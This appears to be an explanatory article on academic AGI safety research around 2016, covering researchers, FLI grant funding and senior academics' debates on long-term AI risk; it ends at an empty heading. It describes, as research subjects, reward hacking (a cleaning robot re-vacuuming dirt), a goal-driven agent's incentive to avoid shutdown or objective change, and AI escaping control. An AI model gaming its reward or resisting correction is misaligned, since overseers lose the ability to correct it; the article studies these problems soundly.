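# University research on AGI safety outside dedicated safety organisations around 2016

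## Which university researchers worked on AGI safety around 2016?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. AGI safety research aims to make such systems act as intended and remain correctable when their designers make mistakes. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers the faults of present-day systems such as driverless cars. In the mid-2010s, most people who worked full-time on AGI safety did so at a few dedicated safety organisations, meaning those whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk from advanced AI or from other threats to human survival. A small number of academics also published on the subject while holding ordinary university posts as professors, postdocs or doctoral students.

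The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on smarter-than-human AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a dedicated institute inside Oxford University that closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is its counterpart at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, mostly funded other people's research and ran the field's first grants competition in 2015.

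Few researchers worked on AGI safety around 2016. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put almost all of the 2014 work at FHI and MIRI, and counted more than fifty organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. Most of those programmes were tiny. MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and Google DeepMind probably came next with three or four full-time equivalents. By comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work alone. The 2016 count leaves out mainstream computer science on verification and control because its relevance is hard to judge, though several of the academics below did that kind of work.

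Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give a pragmatic and a scientific reason to study the safety of AGI before anyone has built it. The pragmatic reason is that precautions can be sensible even against unlikely events, as when a city requires earthquake-safe buildings where earthquakes are unlikely, and they think AGI has more than a small probability of arriving. The scientific reason is that they find future AGIs theoretically interesting and think it is worth asking for its own sake how people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

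### Agents, rewards and values

A household robot whose owner wants a clean kitchen is an example of an *agent*. It receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Its *policy* is the rule that chooses the next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the designer adds a number, the *reward*, after each action. For example, the robot might get one point for every gram of dirt that goes into its dustbag. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

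A *utility function* is more general than a reward. It scores a whole history or its outcome, so it can express a preference such as "the kitchen is clean by six and the cat is unharmed". A history is a sequence h = a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₙeₙ, where each a is an action and each e is the percept that follows it. A policy π maps a history to the next action, and a utility function u maps a history to a number. If the percepts contain rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the simplest RL agent has the utility function u(h) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, though designers often give later rewards less weight.

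Suppose the algorithm learns to empty the dustbag and vacuum up the same dirt again. The reward rises, but the kitchen gets no cleaner. *Value alignment* means making the system's objective match what people want, which here is a clean kitchen rather than a high count of grams of dirt. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes it as training systems to understand what a human really wants, "rather than just relying on initial programming".

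Everitt and colleagues define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition Hutter had worked out with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. The definition does not require the goals to be good, so greater intelligence would only make the dirt-counting robot better at raising the count. If its owner tries to stop it, the definition suggests that the more capable of the two will usually prevail.

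### Who the researchers were

Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) relied mainly on proofs. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run in full. He and his students, including Tom Everitt and Jan Leike, studied what a very capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own goals or interfere with its reward.

At the University of California, Berkeley, Stuart Russell wanted machines that learn what people want instead of pursuing an objective their designer fixed in advance. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which gave his views on risk an audience that MIRI's did not have. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, published a list of his collaborators at three universities with its grant: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science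 at Berkeley, Tom Griffiths in psychology there, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

The largest group of academics shared little besides a funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's 2015 competition produced 37 awards, 32 for research projects and the rest for a research centre, conferences and education. Going by the affiliations in FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 25 of the 32 projects had a lead researcher at a university. The researchers ranged widely in seniority. Percy Liang, an assistant professor at Stanford, had a project on detecting when a learning system is about to fail (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, 2016). Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wanted to apply formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof) to agents that reason about modified versions of themselves (*AI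 Researcher Ramana Kumar*, 2016). Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington worked on building ethical constraints into AI systems.

How much of this work was AGI safety is debatable. Ramana Kumar's project plainly was, because it started from the problem of a self-improving agent that must be able to trust its successor. Heather Roff of the University of Denver had a grant to study lethal autonomous weapons, which do not depend on AGI. Most of the machine-learning projects fall in between. For example, a method that warns when a network is going to be wrong is useful in a car today, but it is unclear from the grant titles whether it would still work on a far more capable system.

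A few other academics studied AGI itself. Bas Steunebrink worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory with ties to two universities in Lugano, on systems that improve themselves through small, reversible changes and keep the ones that experience supports. In his project summary for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, he dismissed the proof-based approach as "not proving much at all" because of its unrealistic assumptions. FLI also funded Ramana Kumar's proofs in that round. Seth Herd at the University of Colorado studied whether a brain-like AI's motives would stay stable, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville co-wrote a 2016 paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI.

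| Group | People | Places | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra group | Marcus Hutter, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike (until 2016) | Australian National University | Proofs about ideal agents that can alter their goals or their reward |
| Berkeley group | Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Tom Griffiths | UC Berkeley, with partners at Cornell and Michigan | Machines that learn human objectives |
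| Holders of early safety grants | Percy Liang, Thomas Dietterich, André Platzer, Ramana Kumar, Vincent Conitzer, Daniel Weld | Stanford, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge, Duke, Washington | Failure detection, formal verification, machine ethics |
| AGI researchers elsewhere | Bas Steunebrink, Seth Herd, Roman Yampolskiy | IDSIA, Colorado, Louisville | Self-improving and brain-like designs, misuse |

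The rows overlap. Russell, Selman and Wellman all held FLI grants, and so did Steunebrink and Herd.

### The list of October 2016

On 11 October 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that five of its people would take questions the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. A reader who already knew of MIRI's team and of Russell asked who else was worth following on the problem of controlling advanced AI. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's Chief Operating Officer, replied in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016).

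Bourgon called his list quick and non-exhaustive, and he left out MIRI's own staff and associates unless they also belonged to another group. The list begins with Russell and the new Berkeley centre, followed by FHI's technical team, including Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler, Owain Evans and Jan Leike. It then names the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that restated worries about accidents as problems for machine-learning researchers: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, all by then at OpenAI; Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain; and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. After them come DeepMind's safety team under Laurent Orseau and, finally, "various other individual academics". As examples of these academics, Bourgon pointed to FLI's grant recipients and the speakers at a colloquium MIRI had run that summer.

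Of the twelve people named, six worked at company or non-profit AI laboratories, four worked at FHI, and only Russell and Steinhardt held ordinary university posts. Hutter and Everitt are not named, but Hutter's former student Leike is listed under FHI.

Bourgon's list, given in a forum comment, names people he followed and is not a ranking. His phrase "various other individual academics" covered a fair number of people. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), the summer colloquium, which FHI co-hosted, ran for 22 days and drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions. Still, the list suggests that Bourgon, who was close to the field, thought of it as a handful of organisations and everyone else.

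### Where the boundary runs

The boundary between dedicated organisations and other university research is mostly unclear, and FHI is the obvious difficulty. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the institute as part of the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy, so its researchers were academics by any normal standard. FHI still counts as a dedicated organisation here because of its stated purpose. The count below therefore leaves out Owain Evans, who was a research fellow at FHI, although FLI's report gives his affiliation as the University of Oxford. Without him, 24 of the 32 research projects had a lead researcher in an ordinary university post. These include the project led by Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist with a grant from the same competition.

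In 2016, Russell and his students went from being a university research group with an interest in safety to being part of a centre dedicated to it, on the same campus and with the same ideas. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2016) dates the news of its launch to 29 August 2016. The papers on the centre's website at the end of that year all seem to predate its founding. It makes more sense to treat the group as university researchers, since the work began in an ordinary department and Russell remained a professor there.

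The Canberra group was based at a university but had ties to MIRI. Its 2016 paper on self-modification, with Everitt as first author, grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI sponsored to get outside researchers working on its problems. It is hard to say how much credit MIRI should get for the paper, because Hutter's group was already producing a good deal of related theory.

Leike is even harder to assign to one institution. FHI hired him in 2016, and he later moved to DeepMind but remained an FHI research associate. At a 2016 conference on uncertainty in AI, he presented one paper with two MIRI researchers and won the best student paper prize for another, whose co-authors were Hutter, Orseau at DeepMind and Tor Lattimore at the University of Alberta. FHI lists both papers among its own achievements in AI safety, though the prize paper could be credited to any of four institutions.

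Students and recent graduates moved around most. Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with researchers from Google and OpenAI. The FLI award in his name paid for a summer programme in applied rationality rather than his research. FLI's report lists Christiano at Berkeley, but he was at OpenAI by the time of Bourgon's list. Bourgon also described him as a long-time MIRI collaborator.

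Sorting researchers by their ideas works less well. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI research fellow, said in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* that typical AI research looks for ways to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, whereas MIRI asks how one would achieve the outcome given some capability, even unlimited computing power. By that test, Hutter's group is much closer to MIRI than to Liang's group at Stanford. But half of MIRI's researchers had by then started work on a new machine learning agenda, which brought them closer to Liang's subject.

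Everitt and colleagues later mapped the problems that each institution worked on, and found that universities and dedicated organisations shared several of them. They listed corrigibility, or whether an agent will cooperate when people try to correct it, under both ANU and CHAI. MIRI studied the same problem under the name of error tolerance, and FHI worked on the related question of safe interruption. ANU and FHI both worked on corrupted data or reward, while CHAI and FHI both studied how a system might learn its reward from people. Two of the three authors, Everitt and Hutter, belonged to the ANU group, and they inferred the agendas of ANU, CHAI and FHI from recent publications. Another reader might classify the work somewhat differently, but small changes would not make the university researchers look like a school of thought. Even researchers on the same campus did not necessarily share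 a focus on AGI. In a separate research agenda from Berkeley, where CHAI was based, Everitt and colleagues found that the link to AGI "has all but vanished".

The employer at the time of writing is therefore the better criterion, even though cases like Leike's require some judgement. It also reflects a difference in working conditions. Bourgon pointed out in the same MIRI thread that faculty members must fit their research around teaching, supervision, committees and grant applications, and that MIRI's staff faced none of the usual academic pressure to publish. A professor who wanted to spend time on AGI safety had to find funding for it.

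## Who paid for the research?

Most of the money that university researchers received specifically for AGI safety in 2015 and 2016 came through one grants programme, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran and Elon Musk mostly paid for. The programme grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where FLI brought together 79 people for three days of talks on the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, paid for the whole event. According to FLI, the conference led to an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, a document on research priorities, and Musk's announcement that he would give $10 million for research. Musk gave the letter as his reason. In FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them.

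### How FLI chose the projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million of the $10 million gift in a first round and kept the rest for later. Researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could apply for up to three years of support, starting in September 2015. In its call for proposals, FLI suggested $100,000 to $500,000 for a research project and $500,000 to $2 million for a new centre on AI policy.

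The call excluded work that would only make AI more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could meet that condition by studying advanced AI directly or by working on a near-term problem whose solution looked like an important first step. FLI also wanted projects that would otherwise go unfunded, and told applicants that a good candidate for a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant would generally be a poor candidate for one of its own.

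Nearly 300 applicants sent FLI a summary of 300 to 500 words, with a rough budget and a CV, by the first deadline of 1 March 2015. Together they requested $105 million. FLI's reviewers screened the summaries and invited some applicants to send a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts assessed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust the budgets. The main criterion was expected benefit per dollar, so a project with a low chance of success could win if its potential benefit was large. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, roughly one for every eight applicants.

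FLI put the total for this round at about $7 million in its announcement, $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on its page about the programme. The two higher figures are close to the money available, which was $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, but these are the sums FLI recommended, which may differ from the sums paid. The $6.5 million may be what the researchers finally received, though that is a guess. The shares below are calculated from the $6.7 million total.

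### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the foundation Good Ventures. It followed the competition from the start, and its staff concluded after the first stage that $6 million would leave some promising proposals without support. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. It wanted the academics who applied to feel it had been worth their time, because talented applicants who were turned down for lack of money might not try the subject again.

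Open Philanthropy's grant also solved an accounting problem. Musk had required FLI to spend his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Any of the first year's money that went to one-year projects would have left the same amount unspent in each of the next two years. The grant had no such restriction, and Open Philanthropy's staff also helped spread some of the shorter projects over a longer period.

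Open Philanthropy had some influence on who won. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that would probably otherwise have failed at the first stage. Ten advanced and four received grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy also estimates that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before the extra money arrived.

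There were few funders and few applicants, and the two groups often knew each other. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that five applicants had worked for FHI or been associated with it, as had a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision. MIRI's former director had joined GiveWell's staff. FHI and MIRI together received 30% of the money in the round, with most of that share going to a single policy centre. A panel of scientists ranked the proposals, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety field, so none of this shows favouritism.

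Open Philanthropy was more critical of how FLI had handled the applicants. FLI capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institutions. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000, the bottom of the range in the original call, had a better chance. Ten of the 32 research awards were below that figure. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were one reason, and that this might help explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning.

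### Where the $6.7 million went

| Recipients | Awards | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in ordinary university posts | 24 | $3.69 million | 55% |
| FHI | 2 | $1.73 million | 26% |
| MIRI | 2 | $0.30 million | 4% |
| Other non-profits and the Swiss laboratory IDSIA | 5 | $0.54 million | 8% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

FHI's share was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, under Nick Bostrom, and $227,212 for Owain Evans's project on inferring human values. MIRI received $250,000 for its own technical research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on when human-level AI might arrive. The conference and education awards included $180,000 for a workshop series under Wendell Wallach at Yale and $69,000 for a meeting on the future of work under Moshe Vardi at Rice.

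FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Judging by the awards' titles and summaries, about 54% went to computer science, including the projects on machine ethics, 27% to policy and forecasting, 13% to law, ethics and economics, and 7% to conferences and education. The policy share is high because Bostrom's centre received more than four times as much as the largest research project, Stuart Russell's, which received $342,727.

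Much less of the university money went to work on AGI. Six of the 24 university projects have summaries mainly about predicting or controlling AI far more capable than that of 2015. They include Russell's project, Ramana Kumar's on self-modifying agents and Seth Herd's on brain-like AI. Paul Christiano proposed to have a system act on its prediction of what a human overseer would have done, which might keep people in control of tasks too complex for them to check unaided. Adrian Weller at Cambridge wanted to find out whether some AI agents could police others. Bart Selman planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to estimate how quickly AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability. The six projects received about $600,000, a sixth of the university money, and more than half of that went to Russell.

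Five of the other eight research projects, a group that includes Evans's, pass the same test, and those five received about two-thirds of the group's money. Dedicated organisations and small non-profits therefore concentrated on AGI much more than the professors did. Some of the professors' projects are hard to classify, however. David Parkes at Harvard imagined a future with huge numbers of interacting AIs but proposed to study fairly standard problems in economics and learning. Vincent Conitzer hoped that his work on moral judgement would eventually lead to highly advanced systems that act ethically. A generous reader could count both, but would still leave out projects such as Michael Wellman's on trading algorithms and Manuela Veloso's on service robots that explain their actions.

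### How much new research the grants bought

In 2017, when the projects had been running for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy's staff considered whether FLI's grants had led to research that would not have happened otherwise. They thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They thought another nine were unlikely to have happened without FLI and were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. They also thought that eight awards had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

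The staff had also grown more worried about relabelling, where a researcher describes existing work in terms of AI safety and then carries on as before. FLI's rules made this hard to prevent, because a near-term project qualified if it could plausibly lead to something more. The grants were also too small to redirect a laboratory. Many ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Because of the conditions on its own funding, FLI paid the money in a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for professors to plan and hire.

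### Spending across the whole field

In a February 2017 AI Impacts article, Sebastian Farquhar estimated that total spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, roughly doubling each year. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called the data behind that figure a very loose guess.

Farquhar counted organisations and projects that described themselves as working on AI safety, or that people in the field identified to him. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the proportion. He tried to record money in the year it was spent. Because university administrations are slow, he assumed FLI's grant winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their awards in 2016 and 31% in 2017. For companies, he estimated how much time each researcher gave to safety and priced a full-time researcher at $300,000 a year.

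The figure for 2014 is the easiest to check, because almost all of it comes from the budgets of FHI and MIRI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts these at about $1 million each in 2015, which is roughly consistent. The later growth is less certain, because about $1.6 million of the 2016 total is for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Farquhar warned that a researcher who moved from a non-profit to one of these laboratories could cost around ten times as much in his figures without doing more work.

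In Farquhar's project-by-project figures, the twenty FLI-funded technical projects that he classed as academic come to about $1.2 million for 2016. MIRI's technical work, excluding its FLI awards, comes to $1.75 million, about 50% more than all twenty projects combined. Farquhar's academic total includes Evans and two projects at Theiss Research, a small non-profit. Without them, the university total would be nearer $1 million.

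The comparison probably understates the universities' effort, because MIRI's budget had to cover staff and offices, whereas a professor with an FLI grant already had a salary and a laboratory. The $1.2 million is also only an estimate of spending, which Farquhar made by applying his 37% to awards of about $3.2 million, but any relabelled work would make it too high. These problems probably don't change the main point, which is that a typical university project on AI safety had about $60,000 to spend in 2016.

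### Research that safety money did not pay for

Farquhar's figures do not include Hutter's group in Canberra. The group had no award in FLI's 2015 round. Its papers from this period acknowledge the Australian Research Council, the government body that funds academic research in general, and Hutter held an ordinary professorship. The group is missing because Farquhar looked for safety programmes with their own budgets. The result is still odd, because his figures include about $70,000 in 2016 for Wellman's study of trading algorithms but nothing for a group that was proving theorems about how an AGI might tamper with its own goals.

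A count of funding earmarked for safety leaves out researchers who could follow their interests on a salary and a general research grant. This was easier for theorists, who needed little beyond time and students. The count also leaves out the mainstream work on verification and control.

Public funders in the United States were also becoming interested. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence on public agencies than it had expected. It also thought that publicity around the FLI grants might have contributed to the creation of an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, but it had no specific evidence for this.

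### Larger grants from 2016

Open Philanthropy soon began to fund universities directly. In August 2016 it recommended about $5.6 million over five years for Berkeley to launch CHAI, Russell's centre, which was more than all 24 of FLI's university projects had received together. In 2017 it gave Stanford about $1.3 million over four years so that Percy Liang and several graduate students could work on AI safety. It also gave $2.4 million over four years for technical research in Montreal on the risks of advanced AI. Two-thirds went to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill.

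Grants of this size could fund several students through their doctorates, which $60,000 a year could not. Farquhar expected the new centres to spend the money only as fast as they could hire. He also worried about 2018, when the FLI grants and some of FHI's funding would end at about the same time.

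## What did senior AI academics say about long-term risk in 2015 and 2016?

The open letter that Musk gave as his reason for funding safety research was public by 11 January 2015, when Galef (2015) announced it on FLI's website in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000.

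The signatories held very different views. They included Nick Bostrom, who had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people might destroy them, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought such fears were mistaken. Stuart Russell also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the researchers most closely associated with deep learning, signed too.

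### What the signatories agreed to

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mild. Its signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention superintelligence or extinction or ask for a pause, and the closest they came to a warning was the phrase "potential pitfalls". Someone could therefore sign the letter without believing that AGI was near or that people might lose control of it.

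A longer document with the same title accompanied the letter as a set of examples. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began it with near-term questions, such as how automation affects wages and who should be liable when a driverless car crashes. They divided the technical work into four parts: verification (whether the engineers built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security (manipulation by outsiders) and control (whether people can still fix a system after it has started running).

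The long-term part of the document covers the same four subjects for much more capable systems. Russell and colleagues asked how to verify a system that keeps rewriting itself, and how to design one that would let people switch it off. They also wanted research on whether an "intelligence explosion" was possible, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward this idea in 1965. Signing the letter meant supporting this kind of research in general, not every item on the list.

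Bart Selman of Cornell, who contributed to both texts, played down the long-term part. He told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that the letter was partly meant to calm the press, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach a goal in a drastic way nobody expected. He thought "a few people" should study superintelligence, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Within days, however, Musk announced his gift and spoke of scenarios from which civilisation would not recover.

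### Russell's argument from misaligned objectives

Russell was the most prominent professor to argue that the danger was serious. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists answer an annual question, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He pointed out that AI researchers had concentrated on maximising a given objective and paid little attention to where it came from.

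Suppose a designer gives a machine the utility function u, but people care about v. The machine estimates the expected value E[u | a] for each available action a and picks the action with the highest one. Better algorithms and a better model of the world help it find that action, but E[v | a] will be high only if u and v happen to agree about it. Russell used the familiar example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It might invent extraordinary technology and still turn everything within reach into paper clips, which is a stupid decision by any human standard.

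The argument requires a machine capable enough to find options its designers did not foresee and free enough to act on them, but the machine need not be malicious or conscious. Russell also admitted that nobody yet knew how much the damage from a small error in the objective would grow as the machine became more capable. If the damage stayed small, ordinary testing might be enough.

He was fairly optimistic about a solution, because people have left an enormous record of what they do and how they feel about it, and a machine could learn their values from that record. He also thought companies had a commercial reason to work on the problem, because nobody would want a domestic robot that misunderstands its owner.

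Russell used a story from nuclear physics to answer people who said there was no conceivable risk for centuries. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day.

The story is a good argument against being certain that AGI is impossible or centuries away. It is weaker evidence that AGI might arrive suddenly, since Szilard had only an idea in 1933 and the first reactor did not run until 1942. It is also a hand-picked case, and experts have dismissed many other predictions that never came true.

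### Professors who expected machines to overtake people

Journalists in 2015 often contrasted Musk and Stephen Hawking with AI researchers who were not worried. In May 2015, Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, collected remarks from several of the unworried researchers in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on Marginal Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander responded on Slate Star Codex with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of well-known researchers who had repeatedly said that a singularity (roughly, runaway growth in machine intelligence) might be near, or that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous. Either view was enough for inclusion, so the list includes some researchers who looked forward to a singularity.

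David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago was one of the academics who worried about long-term risk. He thought it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He would not commit to a date. He expected the first AGI systems to be safe because they would not be very intelligent, which would give researchers a chance to test ways of keeping later systems friendly.

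Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, spoke at FLI's Puerto Rico conference. He saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes and said that such systems "will not be under our control". He warned that anyone who made superintelligent slaves would end up with superintelligent adversaries. He proposed social and legal arrangements under which humans and AI systems could live together, rather than greater efforts at control. He also thought that ordinary humans would inevitably matter less.

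Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, called Russell's concerns reasonable. His own theoretical design, the Gödel machine, changes its code only when it can prove that the change is good according to its initial utility function, so a careful designer could start it on the right path. But Schmidhuber expected other people to build competing machines with different utility functions. He expected the goals better suited to the physical universe to survive, whether or not people preferred them.

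Marcus Hutter had written before 2015 about a society of intelligent agents living in a computer simulation. He thought faster hardware would speed up everything in the simulation without necessarily making the agents more intelligent, and that competition for computing resources might then favour the more intelligent ones. He noted that the value of an individual life would suddenly fall, "with drastic consequences". Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was about to publish a book on the singularity. Its publisher described the singularity as both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity to transcend human limits.

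These five took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, but only McAllester, as reported, plainly warned about safety. Alexander also relied on some second-hand evidence, such as a newspaper report for McAllester and the publisher's blurb for Shanahan. His list shows that senior academics were willing to discuss the subject in public, but it is much less useful as a count of people who agreed with Russell.

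### Is human-level AI too far away to matter?

Sceptics most often said that human-level AI was too distant to worry about. LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, called questions about the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also said that most people he talked to did not think they were on a path to machine consciousness, though Russell's argument does not depend on consciousness.

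LeCun's full position was milder than the remark about science fiction. Alexander quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. LeCun compared this to the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that, as Bengio had written, there was "quite a bit of time".

Russell and colleagues made a case for research on robust AI that did not depend on AGI being near. They compared this research to home insurance and earthquake-safe buildings, which are worth a modest sum even if disaster is unlikely. They wrote that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of AGI in the foreseeable future was negligible.

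The insurance analogy is imperfect because nobody knew how likely an AI disaster was, or whether research done in 2015 would still be useful when AGI arrived. An insurance company knows roughly how often houses burn down and pays out when one does. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) also argues for starting early because safety methods might take longer to develop than AGI itself. If so, researchers would have reason to start even if AGI were fifty years away.

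The people who worried most about long-term risk did not necessarily expect AGI soonest. Alexander notes that Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of MIRI, both expected human-level AI later than researchers in a recent survey did.

### Does intelligence bring goals of its own?

Etzioni, in a passage that Naam quotes, made the more fundamental objection that the popular vision of dangerous AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that a computer would not invent its own goals or acquire a will simply by becoming smarter.

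Researchers on the other side mostly agreed that a computer would not develop a will, but they thought the goals people gave it could be enough to make it dangerous. Russell and colleagues explained that a system choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, such as being switched off or having its objective changed. It might also gather information or other resources, since these help with almost any task. Self-preservation follows from the task, even if the designer didn't program it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a review for policymakers, therefore traces the risks of AI to indifference rather than malevolence.

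Etzioni's objection still applies to systems that do not pursue goals over time. A program that labels photographs, for example, has no plan that an off switch could interrupt. The remaining danger depends partly on how much freedom people give to systems that do make plans, which is an engineering and business decision. Etzioni had considered this issue by 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible means of making them safe.

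### Ernest Davis's review of *Superintelligence*

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the more detailed academic criticisms of Bostrom's book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he praised the book's survey of possible routes to superhuman intelligence but attacked the assumptions behind its account of the danger.

Davis doubted that intelligence was a single quantity that could grow without limit. Bostrom had modelled it that way with differential equations, and Davis thought the prediction of a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended heavily on this simplification. He argued that running a machine ten times as fast only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same work if its users were willing to wait.

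Davis also thought that Bostrom had confused intelligence with power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such power. In his view, a superintelligence might relate to people as a human does to a mouse, or more as an elephant does to a mouse.

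Davis's most distinctive claim was that ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why making it follow that morality would then be technically difficult. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not influence them. The machine's designers would then forbid it to do anything most of the group would have seriously disapproved of.

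Davis's argument is weakest here, because a con artist understands other people's morals very well but does not follow them. Designers would still have to make the machine's knowledge of human disapproval govern its choices, and Russell and colleagues point out that no one can prove that a formal requirement captures what people mean by "desirable". Still, Davis and Russell both wanted the machine to learn human standards from the record people have left, and they disagreed mainly about how hard that would be.

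Davis also wanted every such machine to contain a hidden device that would cut its power, or set off a small grenade, when it received a signal. He accepted that general AI was potentially dangerous, and he had no objection to rules that would stop AI research "far short of human intelligence", like the guidelines that biologists drew up at Asilomar for recombinant DNA. He saw no need for such rules to affect research in the foreseeable future. Many people who were much more worried than Davis did not accept such a limit on research.

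### Could an intelligence explosion happen?

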